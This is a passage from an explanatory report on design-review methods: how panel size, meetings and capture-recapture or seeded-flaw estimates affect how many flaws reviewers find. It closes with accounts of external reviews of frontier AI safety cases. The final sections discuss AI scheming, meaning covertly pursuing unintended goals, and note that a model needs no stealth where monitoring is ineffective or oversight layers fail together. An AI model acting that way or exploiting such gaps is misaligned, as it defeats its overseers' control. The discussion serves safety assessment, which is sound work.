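After training, an inspector can usually tell whether the procedure feels easier, whether she works faster and whether she can explain her findings. She can't tell how many flaws she missed, because she would need to know what they were to count them. Suppose a trainee reads the payment agent's design before a course and, after an hour of uncertainty, reports only the shared payment key. After the course, she finds a shared key in a similar design within ten minutes and describes the problem well. She has good reason to feel more confident, but if she again misses the unlogged emails and the one-minute rule, her recall is still one in three.

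The Maryland results show that these impressions can differ widely from recall. Five teams said that observing had made the second inspector more confident or efficient, and none wrote that it had hurt them. Yet among the less experienced students who read the garage document, those who had observed first found fewer than half as many defects as those who hadn't. The comments came from an assignment that asked about the effects of observing, in a class run by the researchers who had created the reading technique, so the students may well have looked for something positive to say.

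Such comments can still help improve a course by revealing which steps people found confusing. But confidence can do harm if it leads an inspector to stop looking. The STRIDE students who found the task easy had missed most of the threats. A better check on training is to have trainees inspect an unfamiliar design with known flaws, withhold the list of flaws until they finish, and compare their recall with that of similar people who haven't yet taken the course.

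## How many reviewers does a panel need, and should they meet?

Extra reviewers find extra flaws, but far fewer than a simple calculation predicts, because people tend to miss the same ones. Three or four reviewers who read in different ways are probably a better use of effort than six who read alike. In design inspections, meetings seem to find few new flaws, and their clearest measured benefit is removing false reports. Most of this evidence comes from students reading requirements, and the main industrial experiment was on code.

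### The simple calculation and its flaw

The earlier calculation for three checklist readers works for a panel of any size. If each of n reviewers has the same independent chance p of finding any given flaw, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the panel pools everyone's reports, its recall is

panel recall = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5, three reviewers find 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the flaws and six find 98.4%. The inspectors of the home monitoring system had a recall of about 50%, so by this formula six of them together would miss less than one of its 47 flaws.

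This is too hopeful because some flaws are harder to find than others. Take a design with 50 flaws, of which 25 are easy (each reviewer finds them with probability 0.9) and 25 are hard (probability 0.1). A single reviewer still finds half of them on average. But three reviewers find

easy: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

hard: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

which averages to about 64%. Six reviewers find about 73%. The second and third reviewers mostly find the easy flaws again.

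The reviewers in this example never influence each other. They miss the same flaws only because those flaws are hard for everybody. Any variation in difficulty has this effect, so putting an average recall into the formula overestimates what a panel finds. Finding 90% of the flaws would take four reviewers if all flaws were equally hard, but sixteen in the easy/hard case.

Pooling also lowers precision. Suppose each reviewer makes two false reports, about as many as the typical home monitoring inspector, and no two reviewers make the same one. The real flaws overlap and the false reports don't, so the false ones make up a growing share of the list:

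| Reviewers | Recall if all flaws are equally hard | Recall in the easy/hard case | Real flaws on the list | False reports | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25.0 | 2 | 93% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 29.5 | 4 | 88% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 64% | 31.8 | 6 | 84% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 73% | 36.7 | 12 | 75% |

(The last three columns are for the easy/hard case.)

Later reviewers add few new flaws, which the pooled precision of 84% doesn't show. The third reviewer adds about 2.3 new flaws and two false reports. The sixth adds 1.5 new flaws and two false reports, so whoever checks that reviewer's new items will reject more than half of them.

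### Several teams reading one document

The best measurements of how recall grows as reviewers are added come from N-fold inspection, in which N separate teams inspect the same document and a moderator merges their lists. Martin and Tsai proposed it in *N-Fold inspection* for requirements documents in critical systems. In a later experiment, researchers planted 99 faults in the requirements document for a railway control system, and nine teams of three students inspected the document. One team found 35% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 78%.

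If all the faults had been equally hard to find, nine teams would have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or about 98%, of them. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) report in *A Review of Software Inspections* that the nine teams spent 324 person-hours, or 36 per team. The average team spent about one person-hour per fault, but going from one team to nine took nearly seven person-hours for each additional fault.

Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, got similar results with students in Israel and much shorter documents. In the requirements for a costume shop, one team of final-year students found 39% of the defects, and seven teams together found 83%. In the requirements for a missile launcher, one team found 36% and eight teams together found 76%. Students near the start of their degrees did worse on the same documents. One team found 20–23% of the defects,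 and seven or eight teams together found about 60%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues also measured difficulty directly by counting how many teams found each fault. In one run with seven teams and 18 faults, no fault was found by every team, and all seven missed the same three. Across their experiments, a team's chance of finding a fault fell roughly in a straight line from 0.9 for the easiest fault to zero for the hardest. Real faults thus seem to range from easy to very hard, rather than falling into two groups as in the example above.

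They conclude from this pattern that final-year students could find at most about 80% of the faults, however many teams took part. That ceiling is doubtful because they gave a fault a probability of zero if no team found it. If each team had a 10% chance of finding a fault, all seven teams would miss it almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). Also, with a ceiling of 80%, their formula predicts that nine teams would find 71% of the faults, but the nine railway teams found 78%. So more teams might well have found more faults, but only a few per extra team.

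### Two reviewers or four

The main industrial experiment on team size took place at Lucent Technologies. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes 88 inspections that professional developers carried out over 18 months while building a compiler. The researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review each piece of code, and whether one team or two would inspect it. When there were two teams, they also chose whether the code's author had to repair the defects found by the first team before the second team began.

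Teams of two and four found about the same number of defects per thousand lines, and both found more than single reviewers. Two separate pairs did no better than one team of four. Repairing defects between sessions didn't clearly help, and with two-person teams it raised the typical wait before the final meeting from about 10 working days to 20.

These results are weaker than they look because the researchers didn't know how many defects the code contained and so could not measure recall. They compared 26 single-session inspections by pairs with 13 by teams of four, and every inspection covered different code. The 1995 review included an interim account of the same experiment, in which two pairs found more defects than one team of four, but that difference disappeared as more data came in.

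*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) shows how easily an experiment can miss a real difference between team sizes. It simulated experiments using results from 16 professionals who had each read the same software design. With five teams of each size, an experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting that four reviewers find more defects than two do. With ten teams of each size, the chance was 96%. The Lucent experiment was larger, but in the simulated experiments everyone read the same document, which makes differences much easier to detect.

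The follow-up suggests that who the reviewers are matters more than how they are organised. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined what explained the number of defects found in the same 88 inspections. The size of the code, what it did, and whether either of two particular developers was on the team explained about half the variation. Team size and the number of sessions explained much less.

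Some of this is unsurprising, since larger or more difficult code probably has more defects to find. The effect of the two developers is more interesting, because chance decided which inspections they joined. But the researchers picked these two from eleven after seeing the data, so their effect may be exaggerated. Both Lucent papers are also about code, and a reviewer who is good at spotting a wrong variable may not be as good at noticing that a design lacks an approval step.

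Published advice on team size ranges from 2 to 12 people, and Boodoo and colleagues argue that no single number is right. An extra reviewer is worthwhile if the flaws only she catches would cost more to find later than she costs now. In their simulations, the best team had 15 members, the most they tried, once a flaw cost about 13 times as much to deal with later as it cost one person to find during the inspection. In a system that pays suppliers, a flaw that lets large payments through without approval could easily cost that much. That favors a larger panel, provided someone has time to rule out its false reports.

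### Different methods help more than different degrees

*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* tested whether a varied team misses fewer defects.

 For this 2025 experiment, 23 engineering students at Ohio State University inspected requirements documents alone. Sometimes they used a checklist, and sometimes a software tool that ran a model of the requirements through test scenarios. The researchers then combined individual lists into simulated teams:

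| Documents | Team | Recall with two people | Recall with four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | All checklist | 50% | 68% |
| Medium | All tool | 74% | 85% |
| Medium | Half and half | 78% | 96% |
| Large | All checklist | 47% | 63% |
| Large | All tool | 71% | 86% |
| Large | Half and half | 75% | 93% |

The tool was the better method, but the team performed better when checklist readers replaced half of the tool's users. The tool was better for finding missing and unnecessary requirements, and the checklist was better for finding incorrect ones, so defects that were hard to find with one method were often easier to find with the other.

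The table also shows how much the misses overlapped. On the medium documents, a mixed pair missed 22% of the defects. If a second mixed pair missed defects independently of the first, the four people would miss 22% of 22%, or about 5%. They missed 4%. The same calculation predicts that four people using checklists would miss 25%, but they missed 32%. For the tool teams, it predicts 7%, but they missed 15%.

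Mixing students of computer science and electrical engineering made no detectable difference. Reviewers' backgrounds may still matter on a panel, because these students all had the same training in inspection and the same documents, and their subjects are much closer than, say, accounting and security. The p-values in the paper are too small, because the simulated teams reuse the same 23 people many times, but the advantage of mixed methods is large and appears with documents of every size.

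### Do meetings find new flaws?

McCarthy and colleagues cite a finding from Lawrence Votta's 1993 case study at AT&T that only about 5% of design faults were first found in meetings. Later papers co-written by Votta differ on whether the study covered 13, 20 or 50 inspections, but all give the 5% figure. He proposed replacing the meeting with short, separate conversations between the author and each reviewer.

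The much higher figure for code inspections was an early count from the Lucent experiment, whose final figure was 30%. Porter and colleagues suggest that code and design inspections may differ because people prepare for them differently and because design inspections may involve more people, who find more defects before the meeting.

The share of flaws first found in a meeting is a poor measure of what the meeting achieved, because reviewers who spent the same hours reading alone might have found just as many. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students. Some read alone and then met, while others read alone twice. According to the 1995 review, the students who never met found more new faults in the second round and more in total. McCarthy and colleagues cautioned that they had too little data for a definite conclusion.

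Teams can also lose flaws in meetings. The 1995 review describes an experiment in which 48 graduate students, in teams of three, inspected requirements. The new flaws they found in meetings were offset by flaws that a member had found beforehand but the team failed to record. According to the review, meetings can go wrong when people leave the work to others, go along with the majority, keep quiet for fear of looking stupid, or let one person dominate.

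### Do meetings remove false reports?

Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared undergraduates who searched for defects together with undergraduates who searched alone and pooled their lists. According to Boodoo and colleagues, the groups that met made fewer false reports but spent more effort per defect, and the experiment did not show that they found more defects.

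The Lucent figures support the same conclusion. About half of the issues that reviewers raised on their own were false, compared with 22% of those on the lists the meetings produced. Most of the rest concerned style or readability, and only 18% were defects that would affect how the program ran.

However, a meeting that removes false reports may also remove real ones. Consider three reviewers in the easy/hard case, with 31.8 real flaws and 6 false reports on their pooled list. Suppose they keep only what at least two of them reported. All the false reports disappear, but recall becomes

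easy: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

hard: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

which averages to exactly 50%, the same as one reviewer working alone. The panel has thrown away nearly all the hard flaws it found, because usually only one person had noticed them.

Review meetings at Lucent may have discarded real defects. Two reviewers there rarely listed the same defect, so teams of four should have brought roughly twice as many to the meeting as teams of two. But teams of four also rejected a larger share of the issues their members raised. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those issues were real, though they didn't check.

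A panel should therefore decide each report on its merits, never by how many members noticed the problem. In the example, the reports from only one member include 6.8 real flaws and 6 false reports, so careful discussion is most useful there. The person who made the report should show where the problem is in the design, and anyone who wants to reject the report should point to the part of the design that prevents the problem. If nobody can do either, the panel can ask the developer.

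### Dividing the work in a small panel

A small panel can't rely on numbers to catch hard flaws, so it makes sense to have its members look for different ones. Suppose each of three reviewers concentrates on a third of the hard flaws and finds those with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. In exchange, she finds only 77% of the easy flaws, which keeps her own recall at 50%. The panel then finds

easy: 1 − 0.23³ ≈ 99%

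hard: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 60%

or about 79% overall. That is better than the 73% from six reviewers who all read in the same way.

The size of that benefit depends on numbers we made up, and the experimental results conflict on whether using different perspectives produces it. *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) reports that teams reading requirements from different perspectives overlapped less and found significantly more defects than checklist teams. The Osaka teams also overlapped less but found no more defects. Dividing the review this way only works if concentrating on one area makes a reviewer much better at it, which probably requires enough time and some relevant knowledge.

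Dividing the work too strictly is also risky. Porter and colleagues note that many practitioners are reluctant to give up overlapping responsibilities, because defects may fall outside the narrow areas they assign. For the payment agent, one reviewer could trace payments through every kind of failure, another could try to reconstruct past actions from the log, and a third could check who holds which keys and permissions. None of them would necessarily check whether the supplier database lets anyone change bank details. It would be sensible for each reviewer to also spend some time reading the whole design without a set task.

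### When discussion is worth the time

In most of these experiments, one person could understand the document and find any of the known flaws alone. That may not be true for a panel that is new to a complicated system. If the reviewers have different ideas of what the tool gateway does, their misunderstandings will lead them to report false flaws and miss real ones. An hour with the engineer who designed it could prevent both, and Fagan's original procedure included such an overview before anyone read the design alone.

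Some flaws also become visible only when reviewers combine what they know. Suppose the reviewer who studies approvals knows that the €1,000 limit applies to each payment separately, and the reviewer who studies invoices knows that the agent may pay one invoice in several instalments. Neither fact looks like a flaw by itself, but together they mean that the agent can pay a €5,000 invoice without anyone's approval. Such flaws are easier to miss when reviewers divide the work, and talking to each other helps catch them. No experiment described here measured how often that happens, so this argument for meetings is plausible but isn't an experimental result.

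Meetings also have benefits that defect counts leave out. They spread knowledge of the system to less experienced reviewers, and Boodoo and colleagues cite a report that people prepare more thoroughly when they expect a meeting. *PBR vs. checklist* found that meetings helped checklist teams much more than they helped perspective teams, both in finding new defects and in removing false ones, so a panel that already divides its work well may need less meeting time.

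If reviewers discuss their suspicions before writing them down, the first confident speaker can steer everyone towards the same part of the design. To avoid this, a panel could start with a briefing on how the system works, have everyone read alone and hand in a written list, and only then meet. It should keep the original lists and record why it rejected any item, so that reviewers can pool what they know without losing concerns that only one of them raised.

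## Can a panel estimate how many flaws it has missed?

A panel can make a rough estimate from how much its members' findings overlap, a method known as capture-recapture. The estimate is usually too low, and the most thorough test on real documents suggests the method needs at least four reviewers. A panel can also have someone plant known flaws in the design, then count how many it finds. This works with any number of reviewers, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so it can overstate the share of flaws the panel catches.

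### Estimating from overlap

Biologists developed capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. In a review, one person's findings correspond to the marked deer, and another's to the second catch.

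Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a design and Ben finds 10, and 6 of Ben's flaws are also on Ana's list. Ana found 60% of the flaws that Ben found, so her recall is probably about 60%. If her 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the design has 20:

estimated total = Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws / flaws both found = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so we estimate that they missed 4.

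Ana and Ben don't have to be equally good at finding flaws, but the calculation does depend on some other assumptions:

- They read independently. If Ben has seen Ana's list, he will probably report more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.
- Every flaw is equally easy to find.
- They match their reports correctly. Two people can describe the same flaw in different words or point to different parts of the design. If Ana and Ben fail to recognise two of their six shared flaws, the estimate rises from 20 to 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.
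- Their reports are all real. If each of them also makes two false reports, the estimate becomes 14 × 12 / 6 = 28.

Even if panel members read separately, compare their lists carefully and check each reported flaw, subtle flaws will still be harder to find than obvious ones.

### When agreement is misleading

Take the earlier design with 25 easy flaws (detection probability 0.9) and 25 hard ones (0.1). Ana and Ben each find 25 flaws on average. The number they both find is

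25 × 0.9² + 25 × 0.1² = 20.5

so the estimated total is

25 × 25 / 20.5 ≈ 30.5

Ana and Ben have found 29.5 different flaws, which is 59% of the total, and 20.5 remain. But they would think that only one remained and that they had found 97%.

When two reviewers list mostly the same flaws, they may have found nearly every flaw or only the obvious ones, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

The size of the error depends on how much the flaws vary in difficulty. Let CV be the standard deviation of the flaws' detection probabilities divided by their mean. Then, on average,

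estimated total ≈ true total / (1 + CV²)

In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so CV is 0.8 and the estimate is 50 / 1.64, or about 30.5.

Simulations confirm that the error can be this large. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, always with two inspectors and 30 defects. They recommend a slightly adjusted version of the formula, which still gives an answer when the inspectors have nothing in common:

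estimated total = (Ana's flaws + 1) × (Ben's flaws + 1) / (flaws both found + 1) − 1

When two capable inspectors read a document with 20 easy defects and 10 hard ones, this estimate was typically 27% too low. With 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones, it was 53% too low.

In the second case, the inspectors found only about 41% of the defects. A company whose policy was to repeat any inspection that found less than 57% should have repeated nearly all of these inspections, but the estimates led to the right decision only 2% of the time. In most of the other situations, the formula did better than most companies' practice of never repeating an inspection. But El-Emam and Laitenberger admit that it was often right less than 70% of the time.

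The error would disappear if a panel could sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. The formula gives 22.5² / 20.25 = 25 for the easy flaws and 2.5² / 0.25 = 25 for the hard ones, and both are correct. But on average, only 0.25 hard flaws are found by both Ana and Ben. About 78% of such pairs (0.99²⁵) would find no hard flaws in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

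In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tested a practical version of this idea on a text with spelling and grammar mistakes. They sorted the errors by how many people had found them. One way of sorting reduced the underestimation, and another made the estimates too high.

### Models that allow for differences

Biologists have the same problem, since some animals are harder to catch than others, and they have developed several models to deal with it. The simplest, M0, assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and all reviewers are equally good. Mt allows for differences between reviewers, Mh allows for differences between flaws, and Mth allows for both. The basic formula for two reviewers is based on Mt.

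The usual way to make an estimate with Mh is the jackknife, which relies on flaws that only one person found. If only one reviewer noticed a flaw, the panel could easily have missed it, so many such flaws suggest that there are others nobody noticed. For k reviewers, the simplest version is

estimated total = flaws found + (k − 1)/k × flaws found by only one reviewer

We can try it on the 50 easy and hard flaws:

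| Reviewers | Flaws found | Found by only one reviewer | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 33.6 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 36.7 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 13.3 |

The jackknife does better than the basic formula, but when six reviewers have missed 13 flaws, it estimates that they have missed about 7. With two reviewers, its estimate of the total can never exceed one and a half times the number found, however many flaws there are.

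### How accurate the estimates are on real documents

Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply capture-recapture to software inspections, including design inspections. They didn't know how many flaws the designs had, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they couldn't have known how many flaws they had missed either.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, had a better test. They used data from two experiments in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents without a set technique. There were eight documents, counting revised versions separately, with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight people had read each one. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from those readers, and compared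 each team's estimate with the true number. For small teams, the median errors were:

| Model | What can differ | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | Inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Mh (jackknife) | Defects | −52% | −28% |

With four or more inspectors, the models that allow some defects to be easier to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues therefore recommend using the jackknife estimator with at least four inspectors. Some other estimators had smaller median errors but were occasionally far off, including one estimate for a team of three that was 15 times the true number of defects.

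A median error over many teams and documents makes the method look more reliable than it would be for a single review. The researchers also took the jackknife's typical error for each of the eight documents, ignoring whether it was too high or too low, and averaged the results. The average error was 24% with four inspectors and about 15% with five.

These figures also describe the error in the estimated total, but a panel wants to know how many flaws it missed. Suppose a design has 40 flaws, and a panel finds 30 and estimates a total of 36. Its estimate of the total is 10% too low, but its estimate of the number it missed is 40% too low, at 6 instead of 10.

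Estimates from a panel of two or three are usually too low, and multiplying them by a correction factor didn't fix this when Briand and colleagues tried it. They calculated each document's factor from the other documents, but the size of the error varied too much from one document to the next. After the correction, estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been closer to the true number were much too high.

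Later studies differ on which estimator is best. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and favours "sample coverage" estimators over the jackknife. Sample coverage estimators calculate how complete an inspection was from the share of reports that concern defects only one person found. An earlier study by James Miller found that some models worked reasonably well with three inspectors, so four isn't a strict minimum.

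The direction of the error can also change. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used requirements documents that students had written for a real project, which contained the students' own mistakes. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Natural defects make the test more realistic than planted ones would, but it is harder to be sure that the list of them was complete.

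A design also needs enough flaws for the overlap to give a useful estimate. In the NASA data, some estimators improved considerably as the number of defects rose from 6 to 12, but changed little beyond 12. *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (2008) puts the minimum at 10 to 23, depending on the estimator. The small payment system with three flaws would be far below that, and a well-reviewed system might be too.

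There is little experience of using these estimates in practice. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most research had evaluated the models, usually recommending the jackknife, and that the field still needed reports from real use. A panel could also ask its members how complete they think their lists are. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) reports a median error of zero in such estimates by 30 professionals, but they were reading code, and a median of zero can hide large errors in both directions.

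### How the reading technique affects the estimate

A panel that divides the work, as small panels probably should, makes its overlap harder to interpret. Suppose a design has 10 flaws in how it handles payments and 10 in how it keeps logs. Ana concentrates on payments and finds each payment flaw with probability 0.9 and each logging flaw with probability 0.1, while Ben does the reverse. Each finds 10 flaws on average, but they have only 1.8 in common, so the estimate is

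10 × 10 / 1.8 ≈ 56

Ana and Ben have found about 18 of the design's 20 flaws, but the formula makes their review look poor.

El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore advise against using capture-recapture when two inspectors are looking for different defects, as they do in perspective-based reading. They also warn against inspectors who specialise in the same defects, because their findings then overlap too much. A shared checklist could have that effect if it led everyone to the same flaws and away from the rest.

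*Investigating the impact of reading techniques* found less of a problem in an experiment with students in Vienna, where the estimates were about equally accurate whether the students used a checklist or a scenario-based technique. This may be because people with different scenarios still notice many of the same defects. Specialisation also pushes the estimate up while differences in how hard defects are to find push it down, so the two errors could partly cancel. Counting on that would be risky for a panel whose members read quite different parts of a design.

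### Planting known flaws

Seeding does not require comparing reviewers. Someone plants known flaws in the document without telling the panel where they are, and the share that the panel finds estimates its recall. The idea came to software from air defence, where a radar system showed its operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure how many they noticed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in 1972 as a way to estimate how many defects remain in a program after testing.

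Suppose an engineer plants 10 flaws in a design. The panel finds 8 of them, along with 12 natural flaws. Its estimated recall is 8/10, or 80%, so the estimated number of natural flaws is

12 / 0.8 = 15

and the panel has probably missed about 3. This is capture-recapture with the engineer in Ana's place. The 10 planted flaws are the marked deer, and the panel's 20 findings are the second catch, 8 of them with marks. The basic formula gives 10 × 20 / 8 = 25 flaws in total, which is the 10 planted ones plus 15 natural ones.

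With only 10 planted flaws, chance can strongly affect the estimate. A panel that finds 8 of the 10 could have a true recall for such flaws of anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% interval). If it also found 12 natural flaws, the design could have between about 12 and 27, so the panel might have missed anywhere from none to 15. Planting more flaws would narrow the range, but reviewers would spend more of their time on problems that don't exist in the real system.

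The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite the software reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors, who argued that realistic defects are difficult to plant and that planted ones are much easier to find. If the panel finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, its 12 natural findings imply 12 / 0.4 = 30 natural flaws, of which it has missed 18. Using the 80% rate instead would give an estimate of only 3 missed flaws.

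This could happen with a design. An engineer planting a flaw in the payment agent might delete the approval step, which almost anyone would notice. The one-minute rule is harder to invent because it looks sensible.

Reusing real mistakes should help. For two of the documents in the NASA experiments, the researchers put back defects that developers had found later in the project. A company could do the same with flaws from its own incidents or from earlier versions of a system. But somebody eventually found all of these flaws, so the sample will still leave out the hardest flaws to find.

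Seeding is also awkward when reviewers can look beyond the document. If the company plants a flaw by writing that the agent can change suppliers' bank details, a reviewer who asks the engineers or tries it on the real system will find out that it can't. The company would have to plant the flaw in a test copy of the system as well, or limit the exercise to a stage when the panel works only from documents. It would also have to reveal the planted flaws before anyone acted on the panel's report.

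### What a panel of three to six could do

For a panel of three, seeding is better than capture-recapture, which is too inaccurate with so few people to give a useful estimate. Still, if everyone read the whole design and most of the real flaws appear on only one person's list, there are probably many more to find. Close agreement between lists doesn't show that few flaws remain, because Ana and Ben's lists agreed closely when they had missed 20.

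A panel of four to six could use both methods if it finds at least a dozen or so real flaws. The individual lists should cover the whole design, so members would write them before dividing up the work. The panel would then remove false reports, match the duplicates and apply the jackknife to what is left. If four reviewers found 20 real flaws, 8 of which were on only one list, the estimate would be

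20 + 3/4 × 8 = 26

Reporting this estimate as "probably at least 6 more" would be more honest than reporting it as "6 more". Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) also prefer a range to a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, because a range gives more information about the estimate.

If the same panel found 7 of 10 planted flaws, its estimated recall would be 70%, close to the jackknife estimate of 77% (20/26). Both methods tend to overestimate recall, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that either figure is right. If the two figures differ, the panel should use the lower one for planning.

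## What have outside reviews of frontier AI systems found?

Outside reviewers have found many weaknesses in developers' safety arguments, but few flaws in the deployed systems themselves. One reason is that they usually worked from the written argument and had little information about how the developer had set up the deployment. None of the reviews measured recall, so even a long list of findings doesn't show how much the reviewers missed. More people will soon depend on such reviews. In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

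### Six reviewers and one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, describes one review in detail. The reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend.

DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could, and understand its own circumstances. Showing that it lacks either ability would therefore be enough to rule out such harm. DeepMind tested for both, and the model did badly on both sets of tests.

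Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which explained its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The team first studied how safety cases work. Each member then read DeepMind's argument alone and wrote down any doubts. Next, they divided up the structured work, which included checking the logic, working out how harm could occur, and weighing the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, arguments that DeepMind's conclusion didn't follow from its evidence.

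Several findings concern the scope of the argument. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had limited the argument to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The main claim also didn't mention scheming, so read literally it covered accidents too.

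The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If DeepMind meant the argument only as research, some of these gaps matter less.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a key premise of its argument that causing such harm requires great stealth. They gave two counterexamples, neither of which involved skilled concealment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

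Only one of these cases meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm. They cite an estimate that the CrowdStrike failure cost the UK alone $2 billion or more, but Knight Capital lost less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Because DeepMind claimed that something cannot happen, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim as worded. But both cases were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about whether deliberate sabotage requires stealth.

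Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness essentially checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers considered the 11 tests equivalent to about three distinct ones. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it would lack these abilities in a real deployment.

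### What the first reading found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that many of the review team's later concerns were already among the doubts members listed on first reading, at least once the team pooled its six lists. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance identified more of these concerns straight away. This fits the idea that practice at a closely related task makes people better reviewers, but the paper gives no counts for individual members, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how much the lists overlapped.

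When the team went back to the initial lists at the end, it found four significant points that six weeks of structured work hadn't developed further. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. The student teams that failed to record some of their members' correct findings in meetings had a similar problem, but the reviewers could recover these points because they had kept the original lists.

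In the structured work, two members compiled a list of 20 defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. DeepMind had already noted 10 of these, and the other 10 were new. As with design flaws, the total depends on what counts as one item. For example, the list includes the same concern about misleading test results twice, once for each ability, and both entries are among the 10 that DeepMind had noted.

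Most of the 10 new defeaters concern logic or evidence, but a few concern the deployment. One is that the surrounding system might make up for an ability the model lacks, for instance by giving it more access than it needs. Another is that DeepMind gave no evidence that its layers of oversight were independent, so one cause might disable several at once. A deployment could have these flaws, but the reviewers had no description of Google's actual deployment, so they couldn't say whether it did.

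To fill that gap, they outlined a typical deployment themselves, with 11 components, including a tool gateway, a memory, access controls, monitors, logs and a human reviewer. They say DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Such tests would reveal none of the three flaws at the invented company with the payment agent, because the shared key, the unlogged emails and the one-minute rule are outside the model.

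### The same argument in a robotics company

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply DeepMind's earlier argument to an imagined robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They mainly wanted to test a way of showing whether decision-makers understand a safety argument.

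In the process, they withdrew the justification for human oversight that the company would have inherited from DeepMind, and changed the list of defeaters about oversight. They also considered three problems of timing:

- the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it;
- growth in the agent's abilities during the period the argument covers;
- code that is already in products the company has shipped.

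These changes aren't a count of what the April review missed, because some apply only to the new deployment. Shipped robots, for example, are a problem for this company but not for DeepMind's internal deployment. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the April review, so this was not an independent second review. The exercise suggests that a review of a model doesn't apply to every system that uses it, because each deployment can bring new reasons for doubt.

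Barrett and colleagues report that their analysis led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. These changes were easy to make because the company was fictional, but reviewers of a real company usually have to persuade someone else to make them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports in which the developer Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. Unlike the DeepMind reviewers, METR could usually question the developer and see non-public material.

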